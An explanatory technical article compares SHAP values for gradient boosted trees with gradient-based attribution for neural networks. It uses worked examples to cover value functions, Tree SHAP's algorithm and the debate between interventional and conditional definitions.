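# SHAP values for gradient boosted trees compared with gradient-based attribution for neural networks

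## Feature attribution for trees and for neural networks

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The features might be income, age and past defaults for a model that scores loan applications, and they are pixels for an image classifier. People use attributions to check a model for mistakes, to justify a decision to the person it affects, or to learn something about the data.

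For gradient boosted trees, which are common for tabular data, the usual attribution method is the SHAP value. It measures how far a feature moved the prediction from what the model predicts when that feature's value is unknown. Many methods for neural networks start instead from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. It takes some care to see how these quantities differ and whether the choice between them has to depend on the kind of model.

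### How the two kinds of model predict

A decision tree sends an input through a series of nodes, each of which compares one feature with a threshold and picks one of two branches. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number that is the tree's prediction. The running example is a small tree that scores patients on two symptoms. The first node tests for fever. Only patients with fever reach the second node, which tests for cough. The tree outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for all others.

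One tree is usually a crude predictor. Boosting adds many of them together, fitting each new tree to the errors of those before it. If $F_{m-1}$ is the sum after $m-1$ trees and $h_m$ is the next tree, then

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x),$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that damps each step. Suppose the trees so far give 80 to a group of patients whose true score is 90. The next tree trains on the missing 10. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known implementations, and a default model has on the order of a hundred trees.

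Gradient boosted trees get their name from training, where each new tree fits errors that are a gradient of the training loss with respect to the current predictions. This gradient does not describe how the output responds to the inputs. A tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the thresholds, so its gradient with respect to the inputs is zero wherever it exists, and gradient-based attribution cannot identify which features influenced a prediction.

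A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A popular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$. Training adjusts the weights. Real networks have thousands to billions of them, but a single unit is enough to reproduce the example. Code each symptom as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and take

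$$f(\text{fever}, \text{cough}) = 80 \cdot \max(0,\ \text{fever} + \text{cough} - 1).$$

This gives 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for the other three combinations, as the tree does. Between those four points, the tree's output changes abruptly, while the network's changes gradually.

Boosted trees were the strongest predictors on tabular data for about two decades, but Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran 16 models on 51 hand-picked datasets and found that the best ordinary networks, after tuning and ensembling, equalled or beat them. Pretrained tabular networks have brought a bigger change. They take the labelled rows of a new table as context and predict the other rows without any training on that table. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that every size of its pretrained model scored more than 300 points above the best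 tuned trees and ordinary networks on TabArena's Elo scale, a rating built from head-to-head comparisons. A gap of 300 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 85%. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) also reports pretrained networks ahead of tuned tree ensembles on the official leaderboard of November 2026.

Both of those reports come from companies with a model to promote, and TabArena leaves out very large tables and grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training set, such as new hospitals. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers both, with 142 datasets. Pretrained networks were competitive or better up to 100,000 training rows, while tuned trees and ordinary networks led on larger tables and on grouped data. Several of its authors build pretrained networks themselves, so the results that favor other models deserve some extra trust. *TabPFN-3*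 (2026) claims that its pretrained network beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 datasets with up to a million rows, but *Beyond IID* places the same network far behind on its 22 datasets above 100,000 rows. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the best model of each family on 1,815 datasets, using default settings and an older pretrained network. The three families were nearly tied, with trees ahead on 31.6% of the datasets, ordinary networks on 33.9% and the pretrained network on 34.5%. Someone modeling a table could reasonably choose any of these, and would then want to explain its predictions.

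### Sensitivity and contribution in a linear model

The gradient of a model at an input is the list of the model's partial derivatives at that input. The entry for feature $i$, written $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ changes and the other features are held fixed. For a neural network, the gradient takes little computation because one backward pass through the layers gives the derivative for every feature at once, using the same method that training uses for the weights.

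In a linear model the gradient is something familiar. Write

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

In a linear regression, feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output, and the weight $w_i$ is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Gabriel Tseng (2018) starts from this observation in *Interpretable Neural Networks*, a blog post that introduces gradient methods. He suggests that multiplying the gradient by the input might also explain a neural network.

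The product $w_i x_i$ compares the feature with zero, though, and zero can be an odd thing to compare with. Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands of euros, as 20 plus 3 times the floor area in square metres. For a house of 100 square metres the product is 300, which is the difference between this house and a house with no floor. If the average house has 90 square metres, a more useful figure is $3 \times (100 - 90) = 30$: the area makes this house 30,000 euros dearer than an average one. In general, with $\mu_i$ for the average of feature $i$, the contribution is

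$$w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

For a house of exactly 90 square metres, the average area, the weight is still 3 but the contribution is zero. The two numbers also have different units. If the model measures area in square feet instead, the weight drops to about 0.28, while the contribution for the larger house stays at 30. The weight measures sensitivity, or how fast the price changes with area, while the contribution measures how far this house's area moved the price from the average. These differ even in a linear model, although there the contribution is just the weight multiplied by the area's difference from the average, because the slope is the same everywhere. The slope at one point of a nonlinear model is not enough to determine how far the output has moved.

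### Dividing a prediction among features that interact

Linear models are also convenient because each feature acts on its own. In the fever-and-cough tree, neither symptom adds anything without the other, so it isn't obvious how to split the result between them.

SHAP is based on a rule from cooperative game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Covert and Lee (2022) illustrate the rule with a company in their lecture slides, *Shapley values*. The employees are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the profit that any group $S$ of them would make. In feature attribution, the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

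Let the features arrive one at a time, in some order. When feature $i$ arrives, the prediction moves from $v(S)$ to $v(S \cup \{i\})$, where $S$ holds the features that came earlier. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that movement over all possible orders. With $d$ features in a set $D$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

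The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The features in $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and those after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $d!$ orders in total.

For the tree, suppose the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The patient in question has both fever and cough. Let $v(S)$ be the average output over patients who share this patient's known symptoms $S$. When neither symptom is known, the average is over all patients, one in four of whom scores 80, so $v(\varnothing) = 20$. The average is 40 when only the fever or only the cough is known, and 80 when both are known.

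| Order of arrival | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 |

The symptom added second gets more credit because it completes the pair. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom a contribution of 30, and these add to the starting point of 20 to give the prediction of 80.

Four properties single out the Shapley value, in the sense that no other rule for dividing $v$ has all of them:

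- The contributions sum to the total, $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Game theorists call this efficiency, SHAP papers call it local accuracy, and the literature on networks calls it completeness, which is the name used from here on.
- Two features that have the same effect on $v$ whatever else is known receive the same contribution (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes $v$ receives zero (null player).
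- If one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of their values in the two (additivity).

Additivity is especially useful for boosted trees. The model is a sum of trees, so as long as $v$ averages the model's outputs, as it does here, each feature's contribution to the model is the sum of its contributions to the individual trees.

The formula also recovers the linear case. If $v$ fills in each unknown feature with its average, then learning feature $i$ moves the prediction by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, regardless of which features are already known. The Shapley value is an average of these identical changes, so it also equals $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$.

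Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave these values their current name, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". They treated an explanation as a small linear model in its own right,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They then showed that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions on such a model. One is completeness, and another gives zero to any feature missing from the input. The last, consistency, is a demand on comparisons between models: if a change to the model raises a feature's effect, or leaves it the same, whatever other features are present, then the feature's attribution must not fall.

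Shapley values are unique only for a given $v$, and the theorem doesn't specify which $v$ to use. Two people can both compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and get different results because they represent a feature's absence differently. The calculation also sums over every subset of the other features, which Covert and Lee call intractable beyond about 20 features unless one approximates the sum or exploits the structure of the model.

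The one-unit network from earlier has the same outputs as the tree for all four kinds of patient, so with the same $v$ its SHAP values are also the same, 30 for fever and 30 for cough. But at the patient with both symptoms, the network's gradient is 80 for each feature, while the tree's is 0 for each. The gradients differ because they depend on how each model behaves near the input, including at values that no patient has, such as nine-tenths of a cough.

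### The case for treating networks differently

Tseng gives a reason for explaining neural networks by their gradients that many introductions to the subject share in some form. He describes a SHAP value as a comparison between the model's prediction with a feature and its prediction without it. In his example, a model predicts whether someone wants ice cream from the season and from how much they like cold foods and sweet foods. The contributions for one person, Bob, add up to the difference between the model's prediction for him and its prediction without any features.

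Some algorithms, such as XGBoost, can take a null value in place of a feature, but Tseng writes that neural networks cannot. For a boosted tree, a feature's impact can therefore be measured relative to the model not seeing it, while for a network "we'll need to redefine a feature's impact relative to something else". Tseng uses a reference input, which the literature often calls a baseline. For white handwritten digits on a black background, he suggests an all-black image because it holds no information about any digit, but he admits that the choice is much harder for photographs. He then describes two methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which replace the gradient at a single point with a measure of how the output changed between the reference input and the actual one.

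The conclusion is sound advice, at least in that a network's attributions must be relative to something, but the premise about trees is shakier. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through expected outputs because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, and they make no exception for trees. The calculation for the fever-and-cough tree above also averaged over patients with complete data instead of leaving inputs blank. SHAP values are not limited to trees either. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* applies them to an XGBoost model of bank customers and to a convolutional network that recognises activities from smartphone sensors, using a different algorithm for each.

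The premise about networks is also dated, since the pretrained network of Qu and colleagues accepts tables with missing cells and has learned a representation for them. But when a model accepts a blank cell, its output is not necessarily what it would predict without that feature, because the blank itself can carry information. For example, a laboratory value may be missing because no doctor saw a reason to order the test.

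## What it means to take a feature away from a model

Most models only accept complete inputs, so to get the fever-and-cough tree's prediction "without cough", one has to decide what happens at the cough node. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 explanation methods based on removing features. They define removal as extending a model $f$ to a function $F(x_S)$ that does not depend on any values outside the feature set $S$ and equals $f(x)$ when $S$ contains every feature. For a single prediction, the value function is then $v(S) = F(x_S)$.

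Some popular methods break the first condition. Blurring part of a photograph, for example, leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the predictions around one input, removes a categorical feature from tabular data by drawing a replacement from the feature's other values. For a yes-or-no symptom, this is always the opposite value. When cough is removed, a patient with fever and cough gets "no cough" and a score of 0, while a patient with fever alone gets "cough" and a score of 80. The score therefore still shows whether the patient coughs.

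Plenty of functions satisfy both conditions, and they can give very different values of $v$.

### Definitions that work for any model

So far all four combinations of symptoms were equally common, which meant that knowing one symptom didn't help predict the other, and several definitions of absence gave the same numbers. Now suppose that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. Half of all patients still have a fever and half have a cough, but 80% of those with a fever also have a cough. The patient again has both symptoms, and only the fever is known.

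The most literal way to remove cough is to delete its column and train a new model. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction from fever alone is the average score of patients with a fever, which is $0.8 \times 80 = 64$. Computing exact Shapley values this way would require a separate model for every subset of the features, or about a million for 20 features. The resulting values also describe the new models more than the original one, because the new models' predictions are not based on the original, as Covert and colleagues note.

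Conditioning, the rule in the earlier calculation, keeps the original model and averages its output over the patients who share the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Among patients with a fever, 80% score 80 and the rest score 0, so the answer is 64 again. The two definitions agree when $f(x)$ is the true average outcome for patients like $x$, because its average over everyone with a fever is then the true average outcome for that group, which is also what a good retrained model predicts. They differ when the model is wrong. If patients with both symptoms really score 90 but the tree gives them 80, conditioning still yields 64, while retraining yields 72.

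In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) compared conditioning with retraining on data from a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether someone had taken LSD. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature across these forests agreed with the result of conditioning in the original forest.

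Replacement also keeps the model, but it fills in the absent features from background data without looking at the known ones. In the fever example, one takes each patient in the background data, copies that patient's cough value into the record of the patient in question, runs the model, and averages the outputs. With $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

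Half of the background patients have a cough, so the result is 40. When several features are absent, the result also depends on whether their values come from the same background patient. If neither symptom is known and each draw copies both symptoms from one patient, 40% of the draws have both and $v(\varnothing)$ is 32. If each symptom comes from a different patient, a quarter of the draws have both and $v(\varnothing)$ is 20. Kernel SHAP, an approximation algorithm for arbitrary models, copies all the absent values from one background example, while Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier Shapley method, draws each value separately.

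Using a single reference input $r$ takes the least computation and gives $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. This is replacement with a background sample of one. With only fever known, the prediction is 0 if the reference patient has no symptoms and 80 if the reference patient has a cough.

None of these four definitions requires access to the model's internals. Retraining needs the training data, and the other three need predictions for complete inputs. The one-unit network therefore gets the same values as the tree, even though it cannot run with a blank input.

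### XGBoost's branch for missing values

Trees allow two further definitions of removing a feature because a rule at each node can determine where an incomplete input goes. XGBoost already has such a rule for the null values that Tseng mentions.

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe how the software learns this rule. Every node has a default direction, and a row with no value for the node's feature goes that way. During training, the algorithm tries each possible split with all the blank rows on the right and then with all of them on the left. It keeps the split and direction that reduce the loss most. Apart from terms that are the same for both directions, it compares them by the score

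$$\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}.$$

Here $G_L$ and $H_L$ are the sums, over the rows on the left, of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current predictions. $G_R$ and $H_R$ are the same sums for the rows on the right, and $\lambda$ is a constant that penalizes large leaf values.

Suppose 12 patients with a fever reach the cough node. Eight have a cough and score 80, two have no cough and score 0, and two have a blank entry and also score 0. The loss is half the squared error, $\lambda = 0$, and all predictions so far are 0. Each term is then the squared sum of the scores on one side, divided by the number of patients on that side. Putting the blanks with the patients who don't cough gives $640^2/8 = 51{,}200$, and putting them with the patients who do gives $640^2/10 = 40{,}960$. The first is larger, so the default direction is "no cough".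 If the two patients with blank entries had scored 80 instead, the default would have been "cough".

With only fever known, the input follows the missing-value branch to a single leaf, so the tree outputs 0 or 80 and can't output 64 or 40. The scores of the training patients with blank entries determine which leaf it reaches, and those scores may have little to do with how common coughs are among patients with a fever.

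If no training row has a blank, both directions get the same score, so the software needs a convention. H2O, another library with boosted trees, sends blanks down the branch that most training rows took, according to the documentation page *Missing Values*. At the cough node this would give 80. The treatment of blanks can differ even within one package. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that its trees learn the directions during training, but adds that its linear models treat blanks as zeros.

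### How Tree SHAP handles an unknown feature

It is a common misreading that Tree SHAP uses these default directions. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, which is also where the fever-and-cough tree comes from, set out a different rule in their Algorithm 1:

1. Start at the top of the tree with a weight of 1.
2. At a node that tests a known feature, follow the branch that fits the patient and keep the whole weight.
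3. At a node that tests an unknown feature, follow both branches and divide the weight between them in proportion to the number of training rows that went each way.
4. At each leaf, multiply the leaf's value by the weight that arrives there, and add up the results.

The default directions for missing values play no part in this.

When only fever is known, all the weight goes to the cough node. It splits 80 to 20 there because 80% of the training patients who reached that node had a cough, so the result is 64. When only cough is known, the weight splits evenly at the top because half of the training patients had a fever. The half on the fever side then follows the known cough to the leaf worth 80, so the result is 40.

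The table collects all the values of $v$ for the patient with both symptoms.

| How the model loses a feature | Neither known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Conditioning | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Replacement from background data | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Reference patient without symptoms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Missing-value branch | 0 or 80 | 0 or 80 | 0 or 80 | 80 |
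| Branch averaging, fever tested first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 |

Branch averaging gives the same result as conditioning when only fever is known, and the same result as replacement when only cough is known. Lundberg and colleagues present their algorithm as an estimate of the conditional expectation, but when only cough is known, the estimate is off by 24 points. The error arises because the algorithm weights the branches at the fever node by counts from all patients, half of whom have a fever, whereas 80% of patients who cough have one. A tree that tested cough first and fever second would make the same prediction for every patient, but branch averaging would then match conditioning when only cough is known and replacement when only fever is known. The SHAP values therefore depend on the order of the splits.

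Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP values for the LSD forest roughly matched those from replacement rather than conditioning, except that the most predictive feature received more credit and the others somewhat less. They attribute this difference to the order of the splits, because trees tend to test the most predictive features first.

Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, object to branch averaging for a different reason. Branch averaging visits parts of the tree that the patient's own path never enters, so it can give credit to a feature that no node on that path tested. Their alternative, called Eject, stops at the first node that tests an unknown feature and returns the value that this node would have had as a leaf. For the fever-and-cough tree, Eject would return 64 with fever known,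 but only 32 with cough known, because it stops at the top node. In a breast-cancer model, the choice of rule reversed the sign of two features' contributions to one patient's prediction. Eject gives no credit to features that the path never tests, but it depends even more heavily on the order of the splits.

The SHAP software once relied on branch averaging alone, but Campbell and colleagues report that its tree explainer now uses replacement by default when the user supplies background data. Tree SHAP values for the same model may therefore come from different value functions.

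### The dispute over replacement and conditioning

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditioning but proposed computing them by replacement, assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that the two value functions agree only under this assumption. Real features are rarely independent, and researchers disagree about which definition is right. Replacement is also called "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditioning is also called "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region in which real data lie.

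*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that replacement is the right definition, and that better approximations to conditioning would make SHAP worse. It treats the model as a system whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, one sets its value and leaves the others alone. Setting the fever input to "yes" does not change whether a patient has a cough, so the cough input should keep its usual distribution. This holds whatever the causal relations between fever and cough in patients, because the question is only about how the model's inputs affect its output.

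A simple example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half of the time. The model ignores $x_2$. But under conditioning, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output $v$ rises from 1/2 to 1. The Shapley values for the input $(1, 1)$ are then 1/4 for each feature. Under replacement, $x_2$ gets zero. The null-player property holds in both cases, because $x_2$ does change $v$ under conditioning.

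The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fit a linear model to the health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but when they included BMI among the features to explain, conditioning gave it credit and gave the other features less.

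The size of the effect is easy to calculate for waist and BMI alone if both are scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If the weight on waist is $\beta$, learning a BMI of $b$ moves the expected waist to $\rho b$ and the expected prediction by $\beta\rho b$, even though the model has no weight on BMI. Replacing BMI does not change the prediction.

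Whether this credit is an error depends on what one wants to find out. Chen and colleagues point out that it can expose a model that relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Replacement gave sex an attribution of zero in the copy, while conditioning gave similar explanations for both networks. Someone who used replacement to audit the copy might conclude that it had stopped discriminating, although its decisions had hardly changed. Zero could still be a fair answer to the narrower question of whether the copy responds to its sex input.

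The more serious objection to replacement is that it creates impossible inputs. A record for a four-year-old might get an adult's weight of 90 kilograms. The model was not trained on such records, but its output for them still counts towards the SHAP values. Frye and colleagues tested the effect of this on synthetic data. Normal points had 20 features that agreed with each other up to noise, while in outliers the first five features contradicted the other fifteen. An isolation forest, which is an ensemble of trees that detects unusual points, classified every point correctly. An explanation counted as correct if the five contradictory features received the five largest values. Replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because it mixed values from different points and so created new outliers. Conditioning failed far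 less often.

The experiments in favour of replacement can't address this objection, because they all use linear models, which respond to a feature in the same way whether or not the rest of the input is plausible. Janzing and colleagues compared both definitions with the known contributions $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, and replacement came much closer. But in a linear model, replacement computes exactly those contributions, so the comparison is circular.

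A test by Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation, though it is closer to a practical use. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from replacement. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this follows from the model being linear, since setting a feature to its average lowers the log odds by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is also the feature's SHAP value from replacement. Still, an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs that number, and credit for features outside the model wouldn't help them.

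In a second test, conditioning was better than replacement at finding the features that determine the outcome, whether or not the model uses them. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking the genes by their conditioning values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by replacement, because a gene that the lasso had left out still got credit through the genes correlated with it. Replacement also spread the credit when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features.

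They conclude that replacement is "true to the model" and conditioning is "true to the data", and that the choice depends on the application, though they favour replacement for most uses because people usually want to explain the model itself. (Campbell and colleagues swap the two labels when they summarize this argument.) The division seems right for linear models. For the nonlinear models that most need explaining, being true to the model includes being true to its behaviour on inputs that never occur, which may not interest a user. Conditioning is also difficult in practice because it needs the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of known ones. With many features or continuous values, one has to estimate these distributions with another model, which can also be wrong.

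*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, in which setting a feature also changes whatever that feature causes in the real world. If fever and cough have a common cause, such as an infection, and neither affects the other, this method gives the same values as replacement. If each affects the other in a cycle, it gives the same values as conditioning. If fever causes cough, then setting fever to "yes" makes a cough more likely, but setting cough to "yes" leaves fever at its usual rate. The values are then 64 for fever alone and 40 for cough alone, the same as branch averaging gives for the tree that tests fever first. But the training algorithm orders a tree's splits to reduce the training loss, so the fact that a tree tests fever first is not evidence that fever causes cough.

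## How Tree SHAP calculates each feature's contribution

Tree SHAP applies the Shapley formula to one of the value functions from the previous section and reorganizes the sum so that a computer can calculate it in a practical amount of time. The original version uses branch averaging, which divides the weight between both branches whenever a test uses an unknown feature. With only two features, the sum is short enough to do by hand.

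### Two trees by hand

Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the method with two trees. Model A is the fever-and-cough tree. Model B adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 for everyone else. It also tests cough first, because cough now matters more. The training patients are split equally among the four combinations of symptoms, so fever and cough are independent, and branch averaging gives the same $v$ as conditioning and replacement do.

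For a patient with both symptoms, Model A gives 30 to fever and 30 to cough, as calculated earlier. Model B starts from an average output of 25. With only fever known, half the weight reaches the leaf worth 90 and half a leaf worth 0, so $v$ is 45. With only cough known, the weight splits equally between the leaves worth 90 and 10, so $v$ is 50.

| Order of arrival in Model B | Fever adds | Cough adds |
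|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 45 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 25 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 35 |

The contributions sum to 65, the difference between the average output of 25 and the patient's score of 90. The change of model raises the patient's score by 10 but cough's contribution by only 5, because half of all patients cough, so the average output also rises by 5.

In Model A, cough adds 40 if fever is known and 20 if it is not. The difference of 20 is the interaction between the symptoms, which is the credit that belongs to the pair. Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values that split this credit equally, so each symptom has a main effect of 20 and a share of 10 from the interaction. In Model B, the interaction is still 20, and the main effects are 20 for fever and 25 for cough. With more features, the interaction value averages this difference over the possible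 sets of other known features.

### What goes wrong with a single order

An older heuristic, the Saabas method, follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each tested feature with the change in the average output at that step, without averaging over feature orders. In Model A, the average goes from 20 to 40 after the fever test and then to 80 after the cough test, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In Model B, the average goes from 25 to 50 after the cough test and then to 90 after the fever test, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

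Cough has a bigger effect in Model B than in Model A. It adds 25 instead of 20 when fever is unknown, and 45 instead of 40 when fever is known. Yet its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25, and it now ranks below fever. This drop violates Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition. Cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

The Saabas values are the row of the table of orders in which features are added in the order the tree tests them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* that using only this order gives more credit to features near the leaves. Suppose a tree outputs 80 for patients with all three of a set of symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and all eight combinations are equally common. For a patient with all three, the average output along the path rises from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80, so the Saabas values are 10, 20 and 40 in the order of the tests.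 The output depends on each symptom in the same way, so the SHAP values are all 70/3, or about 23.

The bias in Saabas values can shrink in a large ensemble. *Explainable AI for Trees* shows that they converge to SHAP values as the number of random, fully grown trees on binary features goes to infinity, because the trees together split on the features in every order. A boosted model has a finite number of trees, and their splits are chosen to reduce the loss, so this result does not guarantee convergence for boosted trees.

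The importance scores built into tree libraries have a similar defect. A common one is gain, the total reduction in training error from splits on a feature. With one patient in each leaf and squared error as the loss, the cough split in Model A reduces the error by 3,200 and the fever split by 1,600. In Model B the cough split comes first and reduces the error by 2,500, while the fever split reduces it by 3,200. Cough therefore also looks less important in Model B when measured by gain. Lundberg and colleagues found that the average size of the SHAP values ranks cough first in Model B, as does permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens the model's performance.

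They also showed Model A's tree to 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to divide the credit. The workers had not been selected for knowledge of machine learning. They were told that having both fever and cough had raised someone's disease risk from 20 to 80, and they divided the 60 points between the two symptoms as they saw fit. Most often, they divided the points equally. Fewer people gave more to fever, which the tree splits on first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

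This is weak evidence for SHAP specifically, since any rule that treats the two symptoms alike would split the points equally. A test on Model B would have been harder to pass. *Explainable AI for Trees* extends the comparison to 12 scenarios with simple models and reports that Shapley-based methods matched the human consensus in all of them, while the Saabas values did not. Still, people's intuitions about a tree they can read in full may be a poor guide to how a model with a thousand trees should be explained.

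### Going through the leaves instead of the subsets

Real models have far more than two features. The direct calculation goes through every subset of the $M$ features, and for each subset it may have to visit every leaf in all $T$ trees. With up to $L$ leaves per tree, the running time grows as $O(TL2^M)$. With 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ subsets.

Tree SHAP avoids the list of subsets by working on one leaf at a time. Take a leaf with output $u$, and let $m$ be the number of different features that the tree tests on the way to it. For each such feature $j$, two numbers matter:

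- $o_j$ is 1 if the patient's own value passes every test of $j$ on this path, and 0 if it fails any of them.
- $z_j$ is the share of training rows that took the path's branch at the node that tests $j$. If the path tests $j$ more than once, $z_j$ is the product of the shares.

If the model knows the features in $S$, the weight that reaches the leaf is a product with one factor per feature on the path: $o_j$ for a known feature and $z_j$ for an unknown one. Learning feature $i$ replaces the factor $z_i$ with $o_i$ and leaves the others alone. The leaf's contribution to the SHAP value of $i$ is then

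$$u\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{k!\,(m-k-1)!}{m!}\,E_k.$$

Here $E_k$ sums the products of the other factors over all sets of exactly $k$ known features among the rest of the path. The Shapley weight of a set depends only on its size, so the algorithm keeps a separate total for each size instead of tracking every set individually.

In Model B, the path to the leaf worth 90 tests both symptoms, with $o = 1$ and $z = 1/2$ for each. Cough's share depends on the totals for the rest of the path, which is just fever. These are $E_0 = 1/2$ if fever is unknown and $E_1 = 1$ if it is known. Cough therefore gets $90 \times \tfrac12 \times (\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 1) = 33.75$ from this leaf, and fever gets the same. The path to the leaf for a cough without fever doesn't match the patient, who has a fever, so $o$ is 0 for fever there and learning about the fever removes weight from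 the leaf.

| Leaf in Model B | Output | Fever's share | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 90 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Cough only | 10 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| No cough (two leaves) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 | 35 |

The algorithm builds the totals as it moves down the tree. At each new feature $j$, a set of size $k$ either leaves $j$ out or contains it together with $k-1$ earlier features, so the new total is $z_jE_k + o_jE_{k-1}$. Lundberg and colleagues call this step EXTEND, and their version also includes the Shapley weights in the totals as it builds them. The reverse step, UNWIND, removes a feature from the totals. The algorithm uses it when a path tests the same feature twice, since the two tests must count as one feature, and at the leaf, where it removes each feature in turn to get the totals for the others.

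A path in a tree of depth $D$ has at most $D$ features, and each UNWIND takes at most about $D$ steps. Tree SHAP therefore takes at most about $D^2$ steps per leaf, or $O(TLD^2)$ for the whole model. For trees of depth 10, this replaces the factor of $10^{30}$ with a factor of 100.

The amount of computation grows only in proportion to $T$ because of additivity. Branch averaging works on each tree separately, so Tree SHAP can explain each tree alone and add up the results, without considering how splits in different trees combine. For a classifier, the trees' outputs usually add up to a score such as the log odds, so the contributions are in those units, not probabilities.

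Lundberg and colleagues report that Tree SHAP could explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The alternative at the time was to sample feature orders or subsets and run the model on each, as for any other type of model. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that, for a kidney disease model with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably precise SHAP values and more than three years to produce interaction values. Tree SHAP also has no sampling noise, so running it twice on the same model and patient gives the same values.

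### Background data, one patient at a time

The version of Tree SHAP that uses background data computes a different $v$, in which the values of the absent features come from other patients' records. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that this algorithm is correct, which the paper that introduced it had not done. The approach is again to consider a single leaf, but with only one background patient at a time.

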